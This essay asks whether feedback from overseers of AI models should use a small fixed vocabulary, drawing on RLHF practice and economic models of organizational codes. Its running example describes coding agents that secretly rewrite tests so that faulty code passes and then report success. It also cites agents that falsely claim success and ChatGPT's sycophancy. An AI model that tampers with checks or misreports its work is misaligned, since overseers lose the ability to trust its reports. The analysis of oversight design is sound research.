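# Should Overseer Feedback to AI Systems Be Restricted to a Small Fixed Vocabulary?

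## What is overseer feedback, and what would a fixed vocabulary change?

Overseer feedback is what an overseer, either a person or an AI system working in a person's place, reports about an AI model's behaviour so that the developer can correct it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. This alone does not make the model helpful or honest, and developers have no formula for either quality that a computer could check. They therefore add a second stage, post-training, in which the model produces answers, overseers give feedback on them, and the developer adjusts the model accordingly.

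Overseers can choose from a menu, a fixed list of messages such as "approve" and "reject", or they can write free-text feedback, which is comments in ordinary language. Menus already dominate. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two leading forms of post-training feedback for tasks that no program can mark automatically: preference labels and rubrics. A preference label records which of two answers the overseer preferred. A rubric is a list of written criteria that the overseer marks as met or not met, and the weighted total becomes a score. Both are menus of a sort, so a developer considering a small fixed vocabulary is mostly deciding whether to keep an existing restriction and how tight to make it.

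### The training loop

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop for ChatGPT. The developer gives the model a prompt and has it write responses. The developer then rates each response using a set of reward signals, some of which come from overseers, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

Overseers cannot read everything a model writes during training, so a second model usually stands in for them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard version. An overseer sees a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks one. From many such preference labels the developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score r, under the assumption that

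P(overseer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, which are all that remains of the overseer's judgement at this stage, and adds a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much.

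Feedback can also become a training example. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a method in which a model attempts a problem, a judge (an AI model acting as overseer) writes a critique, and the model tries again with the critique in view. The method then trains the model to give the better second answer on its first attempt, without a critique.

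### Who the overseers are

Many overseers are paid raters. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it hires workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, vendors deliver this kind of work in weekly batches, and a contract of about $500,000 is considered small. Ordinary users are also overseers when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In specialist fields, developers turn to experts. For example, in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 model answers to mental-health prompts. AI judges do a growing share of the work, but the size of that share is hard to tell from outside because, as Lambert notes, nobody has published the balance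 between human and AI preference data for the latest models.

Another kind of overseer approves or refuses, one at a time, the actions of an agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself. The immediate purpose is to stop bad actions, and the record may or may not be used in training later. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to run something but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests partway through the session. Of all the testers, 13.6% refused it, but among those who had already answered 50 or more requests, only about 5% did. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. A choice between approving and refusing can therefore get careful judgement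 or almost none, depending on what people are asked to approve and how often they are asked.

### A running example

The figures in this example are invented. An overseer reviews 1,000 sessions in which a coding agent did something wrong:

- 500 (50%) contain wrong answers.
- 300 (30%) contain ignored instructions.
- 100 (10%) contain invented references, such as a call to a software library that does not exist.
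- 70 (7%) contain unsafe commands.
- 30 (3%) contain concealed tampering with tests: the agent altered the checks on its code so that faulty code would pass, and kept quiet about it.

Real data are similarly lopsided. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions between software developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something. They classified the episodes using seven fault labels and a catch-all, and one episode could get several labels. The most common fault, breaking an explicit constraint, appeared in 38% of episodes, and the rarest of the seven, a botched command or tool call, appeared in just under 3%. Damage that was hard to reverse appeared in 11 episodes, or 0.07%.

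Their method could catch only faults that a developer noticed and complained about, so it gives no measured figure to compare with the invented 3% for concealed tampering. Overseers probably miss some faults of this kind. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of agents that build on their own code over many steps, found that failing agents tend to stop early and report success. In one session, the agent's own checking tool flagged 11 pieces of code, and the agent judged them acceptable. This is at most self-deception, not tampering, but an overseer who reads only the final report would miss both.

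### Six forms of feedback

Suppose the overseer catches one of the 30 sessions. In it, the agent could not get a test of the refund function to pass, so it rewrote the test to accept any result and reported that everything worked. The table shows the forms of feedback the overseer can send about this session, from least to most expressive.

| Form | What the overseer sends | Possible messages | Most bits |
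|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | "Reject" | 2 | 1 |
| Preference label | "The other session was better" | 2 | 1 |
| Rating scale | "1 out of 5" | 5 | 2.3 |
| List of five fault labels | "Concealed tampering with tests" | 5 | 2.3 |
| Rubric with ten criteria | "Not met" for "leaves existing tests unchanged", plus nine other marks | 1,024 | 10 |
| Free text | "It rewrote the refund test so that any result passes, then reported success" | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

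Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly sort feedback by whether the overseer has two options, several, or infinitely many. They define expressiveness as how well a form of feedback communicates what the person means, and contrast it with ease, which is how little time and mental effort the feedback takes to give. Feedback that is easier to give tends to be less expressive. A thumbs-down takes a second, but someone else must then work out what it was about. *Wink* (2026) describes a coding tool whose users could click "Like" or "Dislike" on the agent's work. The researchers had to read hundreds of sessions to learn what had annoyed users, and they identified three classes of fault. A preference label has the same weakness because, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026)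 points out, it collapses every consideration into one comparison, whereas a rubric preserves which criteria the answer met. Free text can also locate the error or suggest a repair, according to Song and colleagues.

The last column of the table is in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such questions can separate four cases and three can separate eight. Each doubling of the number of options therefore raises the maximum by one bit, so a choice among K options carries at most log₂ K bits.

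The overseer reaches that maximum only by using every option equally often. In general, the average is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the options, where p is the share of sessions that get each option. With the invented shares above, the five fault labels carry an average of 1.77 bits per session, against a maximum of 2.32. "Wrong answer" carries one bit, because half the sessions get that label, while the much rarer "Concealed tampering" carries about five. "Reject" carries none in this example, because all 1,000 sessions are faulty and the overseer would reject every one.

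The same calculation with Anthropic's figures gives about 0.19 bits per answered permission request and 0.96 bits per answered plan. These are still upper limits on what anyone can learn about the agent, because a user who clicks without looking provides no information about the command.

Bits measure how many cases a message can distinguish, not how useful the distinction is. A five-point rating and a label chosen from a list of five faults can carry the same maximum number of bits, but the rating grades how bad the session was, while the label identifies what went wrong, which a developer needs to know to stop agents from rewriting tests.

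### A vocabulary can be more or less fixed

Rubrics mix a fixed menu with free text. In the scheme that *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, a judge answers only "pass" or "fail" for each criterion, and the results combine into a reward. But somebody writes new criteria in ordinary language for each prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of its definition of a rubric, whose criteria are explicit, separate statements in natural language that different evaluators can check independently. Rubrics therefore move free expression from the overseer who marks the answer to the person or model who writes the criteria, before anyone has seen what this particular agent did.

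A "fixed vocabulary" therefore comes in degrees. The strictest version is one list for all sessions that stays the same for years. A rubric written for a single task and fixed before marking begins is looser. A list that its owners revise as they go is looser still. Tang and colleagues had two researchers describe 100 episodes in their own words before settling on any labels. They then revised the list over further rounds, merging one label into another because its cause accounted for only 0.11% of the data, but kept the catch-all to capture new patterns. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training, on the grounds that a static rubric may be incomplete or become obsolete as the model changes.

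### What a menu can restrict

A proposal to restrict feedback can mean three separate things.

A developer can restrict overseer feedback by offering buttons and no comment box. Anything the overseer can't express with the buttons is then lost unless someone judges the session again.

A developer can instead let the overseer give detailed feedback and restrict what is recorded or what reaches training. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale and could add notes, but the reward model learned only which answer they preferred. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers also take a majority vote among raters before fitting. A three-to-two split then looks the same as a five-to-zero one, though an auditor can recover the difference if the original answers are still on file. *Pairing Matters* (2026) describes a milder restriction.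 Its reviewers sorted 1,100 failed runs of coding agents into five types of failure. The published counts use only those types, but an adjudicator read the reviewers' reasons and evidence along with their labels.

Finally, a developer can restrict what the overseer reads, for instance by showing only a coded summary of the session. This might protect the overseer from an agent's persuasive prose. Sometimes the aim is just to save resources. Tang and colleagues' pipeline shortened long agent messages by cutting out the middle, to as little as 500 characters in very long sessions, but kept the developers' messages whole. The removed text could easily include a rewritten refund test.

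### Reliability, validity and auditability

Whether a fixed vocabulary improves oversight depends on which of three qualities we mean. The first is reliability, the extent to which repeated or independent judgements of the same behaviour agree. A fixed form does not guarantee it. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had similar training and used the same calibrated rubric, yet their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum.

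Validity is how far a judgement captures what it is meant to capture. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A rater who always reads it as "informative" may give the same answers month after month. That rater is reliable but may be measuring something the developer did not ask about, and checking consistency alone won't reveal this.

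Auditability is how well a third party can later check what the overseer saw, said and caused. For the refund test, an auditor would need the session as the overseer saw it, the overseer's message, and a record of the decision or training update that followed. A bare "reject" leaves the auditor to guess at the reason. Tang and colleagues required every reported fault to come with word-for-word quotations and turn numbers. Two annotators checked 200 of these reports and found every quotation in the original log. They then judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and estimated that 93% of the reports were supported. Linking each report to evidence made this check possible, and free-text comments can be linked to evidence too.

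The case for a menu begins with training, which needs a number. If overseers write comments, these must be turned into scores afterwards, often by another model and out of the overseer's sight. With a menu, the overseer chooses the score directly. Menu judgements are also quick to give and easy to count. Because every episode had been judged against the same list, Tang and colleagues could show that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of faults between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of faults fell. Thousands of free-form comments would not have shown this until someone sorted them into categories, which amounts to making a menu. An auditor can also apply a label's definition to the same session again and check whether the result is the same.

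But whoever writes the menu has to know in advance what can go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic: it flattered users and went along with their doubts and anger. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were one of the reward signals in training, and they probably made the problem worse. Before the release the scores looked good and trial users seemed to like the model, but no score tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the scores and the user trials instead, released the update, and began to withdraw it three days later. The only warning came through free text, though it was vague and OpenAI overruled it. The overseer of the coding agent could be worse off. If the developer had drawn up the list of faults before anyone had seen an agent rewrite a test, and had left out a catch-all, the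 30 tampering sessions would probably have been filed with the 500 wrong answers, and nobody would have had a reason to look for them there.

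## Which problems get a word of their own in an efficient code?

A developer drawing up a short list of fault labels has to decide which faults get their own label and which share one. Economists have studied the same decision inside firms, starting from Kenneth Arrow's *The Limits of Organization* (1974). That book introduced the idea of an organizational code, a technical language shared inside an organization, in which each word stands for a set of situations. Arrow borrowed the term from communication theory, but he objected that two pieces of information can contain the same number of bits and still differ greatly in value (Warglien, 2013, *Language and economic organization*).

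Arrow assumed that people can process only a limited amount of information, that much of the information around them is irrelevant to them, and that the effort of learning a code can't be recovered. A shared code saves its users from having to process the irrelevant part. But an organization's members may never pass on something important because the code has no place for it. Codes are also hard to change, since everyone has to switch at once, so an organization can keep using one long after the circumstances that shaped it have gone.

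Groups develop codes even when nobody designs them. Reagans, Burt and Liu (2026), in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance*, put 465 people into 93 online teams of five. Each team had to use typed messages to work out which abstract figure all five members had on their screens. The median team took almost nine minutes in the first trial. Teams that reached the fifteenth trial took just over a minute, and by then their messages were bare lists such as "priest, swimmer, kneeler, bunny, sitter". Only about a fifth of the teams got that far, so part of the gain may be due to slower teams dropping out. A shared language also improved accuracy more in teams that used more of this shorthand, though the researchers had not preregistered that hypothesis.

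### Frequent problems get precise words

In *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006) turned Arrow's idea into a model. A salesman meets a client who has one problem, x, from a finite set. Problem x occurs with frequency f_x. The salesman has to tell an engineer about it, but they can learn at most K words. Before any client arrives, they agree on a code that divides all the problems into K groups, with one word for each group. The salesman says the word for the group that contains x, and the engineer works out which problem in that group the client has.

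Working it out takes time or effort. The diagnosis cost is d(n) for a word that covers n problems, and d rises with n. Let n_k be the number of problems that word k covers, and p_k the share of clients whose problem falls under it. The average diagnosis cost is then

D = p_1 d(n_1) + p_2 d(n_2) + … + p_K d(n_K),

and the best code is the one with the smallest D. Note that the engineer always finds the right problem in the end. A vague word costs time, but it never leads to the wrong repair.

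In oversight, the overseer is the salesman and the developer who has to correct the agent is the engineer. Suppose the overseer of the coding agent has only three labels for the five faults, and let d(n) = n, so that a label covering three faults leaves the developer with three things to check. The best code gives "wrong answer" and "ignored instruction" a label each and puts invented references, unsafe commands and concealed tampering together under a third:

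0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 3 = 1.40 checks per session.

Call this the frequency code. If the developer insists on a separate label for concealed tampering, two labels remain for the other four faults. The cheapest arrangement keeps "wrong answer" separate and lumps ignored instructions, invented references and unsafe commands together:

0.50 × 1 + 0.47 × 3 + 0.03 × 1 = 1.94 checks per session.

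This tampering code requires 39% more checking, because giving 3% of sessions a precise label leaves nearly half of all sessions with a vague one.

Crémer and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. According to their Proposition 1, if one word in an optimal code is broader than another, no problem under the broader word is more frequent than any problem under the narrower one. To see why, suppose a code breaks this rule, and swap the two offending problems. Both words still cover as many problems as before, but the more frequent problem now has the cheaper word. The swap saves

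[d(n of the broad word) − d(n of the narrow word)] × (frequency of the commoner problem − frequency of the rarer one),

which is positive, so the original code was not optimal. For instance, a developer might have given unsafe commands their own label and left ignored instructions in the group of three, at a cost of 1.86. Swapping the two saves (3 − 1) × (0.30 − 0.07) = 0.46 and brings the cost back to 1.40.

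Proposition 2 is that, in an optimal code, people use a word that covers at least two more problems than another no more often than the other. It needs the extra assumption that each additional problem under a word adds at least as much to the diagnosis cost as the one before, which is true of d(n) = n. The argument again compares the code with a slightly changed version, this time with one problem moved from the broad word to the narrow one. The move lowers the diagnosis cost of every message with the broad word, and raises that of every message with the narrow word by no more than the same amount. If the broad word were the more common of the two, the move would therefore reduce the average cost. The tampering code fails this test, since its broad label covers 47% of sessions and its tampering label 3%. Moving unsafe commands in with tampering would lower the cost by 0.44, to 1.50.

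These codes work best when a few problems account for most cases. If all five faults were equally common, the best three-label code would cost 1.80 instead of 1.40. Crémer and colleagues show that shifting probability from rare problems to common ones never raises the lowest achievable cost.

The limit of three labels keeps the arithmetic short, but in practice five faults could each have their own. Camerer and Weber (2003), in an unfinished draft titled *Organizational codes in the lab*, remark that students quickly learned separate names for as many as 24 pictures. They suggest that coarse categories become necessary when there are thousands of situations and some of the differences do not matter. The number of ways an agent can go wrong is closer to thousands than to 24.

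### Costly mistakes change the answer

A developer who feeds labels straight into training may never open the session and look for the exact fault. *Broad Terms and Organizational Codes* (Sobel, 2016) analyses this situation. In its model, an engineer hears a word and acts on it without finding out more. If the action a does not suit the problem x, the organization suffers a loss L(a, x). For each word, the engineer picks the action with the smallest average loss across the problems that the word covers, and the best code minimises the total loss. The penalty for a vague word therefore depends on which problems share it, whereas in the earlier model it depended only on how many did.

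In one of Sobel's examples, every problem is equally likely. Each problem is a number between 0 and 1, and the ideal action is that number plus one half, capped at 1. With two words, the best code uses one for every problem below a third and the other for every problem above it. The second word covers a range twice as wide, but this does little harm because all problems above one half have the same ideal action.

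To apply this to the coding agent, we need to put a price on mistakes. The following prices are invented:

- Handling concealed tampering as an ordinary fault costs 100, because the agent learns that it can get away with it.
- Handling an ordinary fault as tampering costs 2, for a needless investigation.
- Mistaking one ordinary fault for another costs 1.

In 1,000 sessions under the frequency code, "wrong answer" and "ignored instruction" are unambiguous and cause no loss. The vague label is used 200 times, for 100 invented references, 70 unsafe commands and 30 cases of tampering. If the developer treats all 200 as invented references, the loss is 70 × 1 + 30 × 100 = 3,070. Treating them all as tampering is much better. The developer then investigates 170 sessions unnecessarily, at a loss of 170 × 2 = 340, or 0.34 per session.

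Under the tampering code, the developer recognises all 30 cases of tampering immediately. The broad label covers ignored instructions, invented references and unsafe commands, and the best response is to treat them all as ignored instructions. This is wrong 170 times, with a loss of 1 each time, so the loss per session is 0.17, half as much as before. The table also includes the code with a cost of 1.50 from above, which pairs tampering with unsafe commands.

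| Code | The three labels cover | Checks per session if the developer looks for the exact fault | Loss per session if the developer acts on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency code | wrong answer; ignored instruction; the other three | 1.40 | 0.34 |
| Mixed code | wrong answer; ignored instruction and invented reference; unsafe command and tampering | 1.50 | 0.24 |
| Tampering code | wrong answer; ignored instruction, invented reference and unsafe command; tampering | 1.94 | 0.17 |

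The ranking reverses completely. This result does not depend on the invented penalty for missed tampering being as high as 100. At any penalty above 9, a developer with the frequency code would rather investigate everything under the vague label, and the loss stays at 0.34. The tampering code does better than the frequency code once the penalty for missed tampering is more than about 3.3 times the penalty for an ordinary mix-up. The penalty for a false alarm matters more. If it were 1 instead of 2, the two codes would tie at 0.17, and if it were lower still, the frequency code would win. But false alarms may do further harm that the example leaves out. An investigator who finds nothing in 85% of cases may stop looking carefully, as many testers in Anthropic's experiment apparently did.

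A rough rule for this example is to multiply each fault's frequency by the harm of mishandling it, and to give labels to the faults with the highest scores. Wrong answers score 0.50, ignored instructions 0.30, invented references 0.10, and tampering 3 (0.03 × 100). With the same harm values, tampering would score as high as invented references even if it occurred in only one session in 1,000.

Frequency still matters in Sobel's model. He proves that more frequent problems get narrower words, as Crémer and colleagues describe, if frequency rises or falls steadily along the scale and the loss depends only on the distance between the chosen action and the ideal one. The second condition means that a mistake of a given size is equally bad anywhere on the scale. That may be true for a salesman ordering door handles, but it is not true for a list of faults that includes both a misspelt function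 name and deceit.

Sobel's main interest was in why words group similar things together. In the diagnosis-cost model, they have no reason to. The frequency code puts an invented library call, a dangerous command and a falsified test under one label only because all three are rare, even though a developer would correct each differently. When the loss comes from acting on the word, grouping problems that call for similar responses reduces it, and Sobel gives conditions under which the best code groups them this way.

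Which model fits therefore depends on what happens after the overseer sends the label. If a person or an AI judge rereads every labelled session to find the exact fault, a vague label mostly just wastes time, and the frequency code is a sensible choice. The case for it is stronger when AI makes rereading easy, since Crémer and colleagues find that imprecise language does less damage when looking things up takes little effort. If the label goes directly into a training update, nobody rereads the session before the developer acts on the label, so rare but serious faults need labels of their own. An earlier version of the paper, *Codes in Organizations* (2005), suggests in a footnote that a vague word could also lead to a product that fits the client badly. But it still makes the harm depend on how many problems the word covers, which doesn't measure how serious any particular misfit would be.

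### Neither model has a place for an unknown fault

Both models begin with a complete list of possible problems and the frequency of each. Sobel's model also requires the loss from every wrong response. Of the five faults, concealed tampering has the strongest claim to its own word when frequency is multiplied by loss, but only if someone has thought to list it.

The salesman in both models also sees the client's problem correctly and reports it honestly. But an overseer who mistakes concealed tampering for success won't label it, however good the list of labels is.

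In a study that Warglien carried out with Reinhard Selten and summarises in his chapter, pairs of people invented signs for geometric figures. When the same figures kept coming back, the pairs settled on a short sign for each figure, with no internal structure. When the figures kept changing, the pairs tended to develop something like a grammar, with signs for separate features that they could combine by rules. Combinable signs help with new figures, because a sign learned by repetition is no use for something people will see only once. Ordinary language has the same advantage over a menu, because a developer can understand "it rewrote the refund test so that any result passes" without having met the fault before. Camerer and Weber also report that groups with strong established codes did worse in new situations, but their draft is incomplete, so this result deserves less weight.

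A developer can revise the menu as new faults appear, but overseers have to relearn the code after every revision. Crémer and colleagues conjecture that organizations keep their codes longest when the environment either hardly changes, so that a specialised code stays useful, or is very unpredictable, so that a general code that fits nothing closely is as good as any other. Coding agents probably fall in between. Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of faults over 14 months, which suggests that the mix of faults changes fast enough to make a specialised list out of date, but slowly enough to make a new one worth having.

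### When groups use different codes

Large developers have many overseers, including raters from several vendors, in-house experts and AI judges. Each group could have a list of words suited to the faults it sees most, or all of them could share one list.

Suppose a second team reviews agents that manage servers. Half of its faulty sessions contain unsafe commands, 30% concealed tampering, 10% wrong answers, 7% ignored instructions and 3% invented references. With three labels of its own, this team would have a diagnosis cost of 1.40, the same as the first team. If both teams handle equally many sessions and have to share three labels, the best common code has a diagnosis cost of 1.70. That code gives wrong answers their own label and uses each of the other two labels for two faults.

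In return, each team's developers can take over some of the other team's work when it is overloaded. In Crémer and colleagues' model, the choice depends on whether this gain exceeds the loss of precision. If a corrected session is worth 1 and each check subtracts 0.25, the common code yields 0.575 per session and the separate codes 0.65. Sharing a language is then better only if it lets the two teams together handle at least 13% more sessions. It becomes more attractive as the deduction for each check shrinks, as the gain from cooperation grows, and as the teams' faults become more alike. In a third arrangement, the teams keep their own codes and a manager translates between them. This is best when the deduction for diagnosis is neither very small nor very large.

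Sobel shows that these conclusions hold however one measures the loss from a vague word. They require only that a common code can never do better than separate codes do on average, which is true because two separate teams could always adopt the common code.

A common code can serve a small group badly, because the best common code is the one that would suit a single team with the combined frequencies, and the larger group's faults dominate those frequencies. If the server team contributed only a tenth of all sessions, the best common code would be the frequency code, in which unsafe commands and tampering share a vague label with invented references. The server team's diagnosis cost would rise from 1.40 to 2.66, because four-fifths of its faults would come under that label.

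Crémer and colleagues prove that it is never optimal for each group to add a few words of its own to a common core when one engineer has to understand all the salesmen and can learn only K words. If two salesmen use different words, one of them can adopt the other's narrowest word. This makes some of his descriptions more precise without giving the engineer more words to learn. Repeating the step leads to a single code. Crémer and colleagues call this result too strong for real firms, where the engineer can often learn more words than the salesmen can. An AI judge that reads every group's labels could presumably learn many more words, so the case against letting groups add their own is weaker in oversight.

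In 1994, Microsoft's business units used largely separate codes. They reported their finances in categories of their own choosing, and the company had 18 personnel databases that classified people in different ways. Robert Herbold, then its chief operating officer, said that common categories later let managers understand one another's figures and make decisions faster. The manager for Germany had objected that the local system captured nuances of the German business. Crémer and colleagues use the case to illustrate their model, but the account comes from the executive who made the change.

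### The same word with two meanings

A much more serious failure occurred over Iraq on April 14, 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone, killing everyone on board. Crémer and colleagues, drawing on a book by Scott Snook, describe how the two services understood the same terms differently. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft", but Army pilots did not. The Army crews therefore did not think they were breaking the rule about who could enter the zone, and the fighter pilots did not expect to find American helicopters there. The Army used AOR, for "area of responsibility", to mean the area outside northern Iraq, while the Air Force used it to mean the area inside. The services also interpreted the rules for the electronic signals that identify friendly aircraft differently, so the helicopters appeared hostile.

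Several things went wrong that day, so the case does not show that the word "aircraft" alone would have been enough to cause the shootdown. It does show that people can share a list of words without agreeing on what the words mean. Two groups of raters could both use the label "tampering with tests", but one might apply it to an agent that deletes a failing test while the other applies it only to an agent that rewrites one. Their counts would seem comparable because the label is the same, but they would be counting different behaviors.

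Koçak and Puranam (2022), in *Separated by a Common Language*, used computer simulations to study how groups with different codes come to share one. They found that unlearning old words is a bigger obstacle than learning new ones. The worst cases are "code clashes", in which both groups use the same label for different things. These are probably hardest to repair when the groups formed their codes in different work but drew on the same set of labels, which is a fair description of the Army and the Air Force. These results suggest that a developer merging two groups' fault lists might do better to invent new labels than to redefine familiar ones.

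In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) measured the losses from a merger experimentally. They gave both students in each pair the same 16 pictures of office scenes. In each round, one student, the manager, learned which eight pictures to pick and in what order, and described them to the other, the employee. Both earned more the faster they finished. One pair began with a long description of two men and a woman looking at charts on computer screens, and after several rounds called the picture simply "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". Average completion time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

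The experimenters then merged the pairs. A manager from one pair described pictures to both a former partner and an employee from another pair for ten more rounds. The average time jumped to 130 seconds in the first round and was 111 seconds over the first five, compared with 52 over the last five before the merger. All 11 merged groups slowed down, and even the manager's old partner became slower. Five control groups that had three members from the start did as well as the pairs, so group size was not the reason.

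The participants underestimated how long the merged rounds would take, predicting 69 seconds on average when the rounds took 86, even though they knew how fast both pairs had been and could earn money for an accurate forecast. In *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments*, Feiler and Camerer (2010) later asked people to bid for the extra pay they would need to join a merged group. People's general estimates of the difficulty were fairly accurate, but those who asked for the least, and so joined the merged group, were too optimistic. Weber and Camerer's participants also tended to blame people for the difficulty. Employees rated their old manager's competence at 6.7 on a nine-point scale and their new manager's at 4.8. A developer who sees raters from a new vendor disagree with the old ones could easily make the same mistake and replace good raters who had merely learned another code.

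The damage was mostly temporary. By the last five rounds, the merged groups averaged 61 seconds, and Crémer and colleagues cite a later experiment by Munyan and Camerer in which merged groups eventually caught up with groups that had never merged. But these people were talking to each other, so when a manager asked for the picture with the coffee mugs and the new employee knew it as "cupboard in back", the work stopped until they sorted it out. Raters at two vendors who label separate batches don't get interrupted this way, so they can keep using one word in two senses until somebody has both groups label the same sessions and compares the results.

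## How much information does a small menu lose?

An overseer who picks from a small menu usually knows more than the menu can convey. How much the developer loses depends mainly on the kind of information the overseer has. A handful of options preserves almost everything the developer needs for a decision when that information comes down to a single number, such as how good a session was overall, but loses most of a collection of unrelated facts.

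### One number and one button

Auctions with very short bids show how well a menu can do. *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2007) studies sales of a single item in which each bidder can send only one of k messages. In its simplest example, Alice and Bob each know what the item is worth to them, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The aim is to give the item to whoever values it more. The winner's value would average 0.667 if both could report their exact values, and 0.5 if the auctioneer chose the winner by tossing a coin.

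Suppose instead that each bidder can only answer yes or no. In the best arrangement, Alice says yes if her value is above 1/3, and Bob says yes if his is above 2/3. Alice gets the item if she says yes and Bob says no, and Bob gets it otherwise.

| Alice | Bob | Probability | Winner | Winner's average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2/9 | Bob | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 1/9 | Bob | 5/6 |
| Yes | No | 4/9 | Alice | 2/3 |
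| Yes | Yes | 2/9 | Bob | 5/6 |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives 35/54, or 0.648. Asking each bidder one yes-or-no question therefore achieves eight-ninths of the improvement over a coin toss that knowing their exact values would bring.

The cut-offs look odd, but each follows from the other. When Bob says no, his value averages 1/3, so Alice should win whenever hers is higher than that. When Alice says yes, her value averages 2/3, so Bob should win whenever his is higher than that. Blumrosen and colleagues prove that no other scheme with one bit per bidder does better, even if both bidders are perfectly honest. (The auction also sets prices that make honesty worthwhile, but overseers don't normally pay for their verdicts.)

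The same arithmetic applies to oversight. Suppose two coding agents have each written a fix, a different overseer has read each one, and the developer will keep only one. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a developer who gets one button press from each overseer keeps a fix with an average quality of 0.648, compared with 0.667 for exact scores. Reaching 0.648 requires one lenient overseer and one strict one. If both press "good" for any quality above 1/2 and the developer tosses a coin when they agree, the average is only 0.625. Giving the button two meanings does no harm here because the developer, unlike the Army and Air Force crews over Iraq, knows which overseer means what.

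More options quickly remove what loss there is. Suppose both overseers use a scale with k equal steps. The developer can go wrong only when both fixes land on the same step, which happens with probability 1/k. A coin toss between two values on the same step then costs 1/(6k) on average, so the expected loss is

1/k × 1/(6k) = 1/(6k²).

The loss is 0.042 for two options, 0.010 for four and 0.007 for a five-point scale. Blumrosen and colleagues prove that the loss in the best auction also shrinks in proportion to 1/k², where k is the number of options, when values are evenly spread, and at least that fast for other distributions. Doubling the number of options therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter.

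Follow-up questions add surprisingly little in an auction for a single item. When n bidders take turns and can respond to each other's messages, they do better than bidders who all answer at once, but bidders who answer at once can match any such exchange with messages at most n times as long. Blumrosen and colleagues note that in other problems, banning turn-taking can make the necessary messages exponentially longer.

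*Implementation with a Bounded Action Space* (Blumrosen and Feldman, 2006) extends the 1/k² result well beyond auctions. In its setting, several people each know something and send a planner one of k messages, and the planner then chooses among any number of alternatives. In one example, a bridge is worth building only if its total benefit to two people exceeds its cost. In another, a sender should route a message through two unreliable links only if at least one of them is likely enough to work.

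If the bridge costs 1 and each person's benefit is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a planner who knows both benefits builds only when they total more than 1, and gains 1/6 on average. If each person can only say yes or no, the best rule is for each to say yes when their own benefit is above 1/3, and for the planner to build when both say yes. The average gain is then 4/27, again eight-ninths of the gain with full information.

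The theorem has three conditions:

- What each person knows is a single number.
- Those numbers are independent of one another.
- The value of each alternative is a sum of terms in which no person's number appears squared or to any higher power.

Two overseers who read the same session would violate the second condition, since their opinions of it should be related. The first condition matters most for oversight, because a single number may be enough to say how good a session was but can't say what went wrong in it.

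### Ten qualities and four words

When the overseer knows several things, we can measure how much uncertainty a message leaves. Suppose a quality is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the developer, on hearing a word, guesses the middle of the range that the word covers. A developer who heard nothing and always guessed 1/2 would have an average squared error equal to the variance. Four words that divide the range into equal quarters make the errors a quarter as large, which reduces the average squared error to 1/16, or 6.25%, of the variance.

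Now suppose a session has ten qualities that are equally important and unrelated to each other. For a coding agent these could include correctness, obedience to instructions, safety of commands and accuracy of the final report. Four words are enough to say whether each of two qualities is high or low. That leaves a quarter of the variance in those two and all of it in the other eight:

(2 × 1/4 + 8) / 10 = 85%.

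Other ways of dividing the possibilities do slightly better, but still much worse than four words do on one quality. The table gives the same calculation for larger vocabularies, each used to split as many of the ten qualities as its size allows.

| Number of words | Bits | Variance left, one quality | Variance left, ten qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 92.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 6.25% | 85% |
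| 32 | 5 | 0.1% | 62.5% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.0001% | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | almost none | 6.25% |

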